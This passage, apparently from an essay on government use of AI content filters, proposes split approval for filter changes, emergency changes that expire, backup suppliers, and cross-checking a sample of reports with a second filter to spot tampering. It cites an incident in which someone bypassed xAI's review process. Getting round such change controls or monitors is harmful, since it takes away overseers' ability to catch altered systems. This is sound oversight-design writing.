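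Dividing control is the main protection against the government itself steering the filter. The agency that uses the filter could propose a change, a separate body could approve it, and the supplier could carry it out only if both had signed off. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but by its own account somebody bypassed it, so the system has to block unapproved changes rather than rely on staff to follow a policy. Waiting for approval would be harmful if an obvious bug were making the filter discard outbreak reports, so emergency changes could take effect at once and expire after a few days unless the second body approved them.

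A working alternative supplier protects a government if its main supplier refuses to serve it, raises prices or fails. prue offers as a precedent the Pentagon's rule, from the 1960s to the 1980s, that at least two plants be able to make each critical electronic component. The precedent only partly fits, because two plants making the same chip would reproduce any flaw in its design, much as similar models share mistakes.

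The alternative also has to be in use before the government needs it. The Pentagon had rival suppliers available in February 2026 and still took about seven months to replace Claude. An agency could send a random 5% of its incoming reports through a second filter all year and have people read the ones the two filters disagree on. The agency would then know how the second filter behaves before having to switch to it, and a sudden rise in disagreements might reveal that somebody had changed one of the filters.
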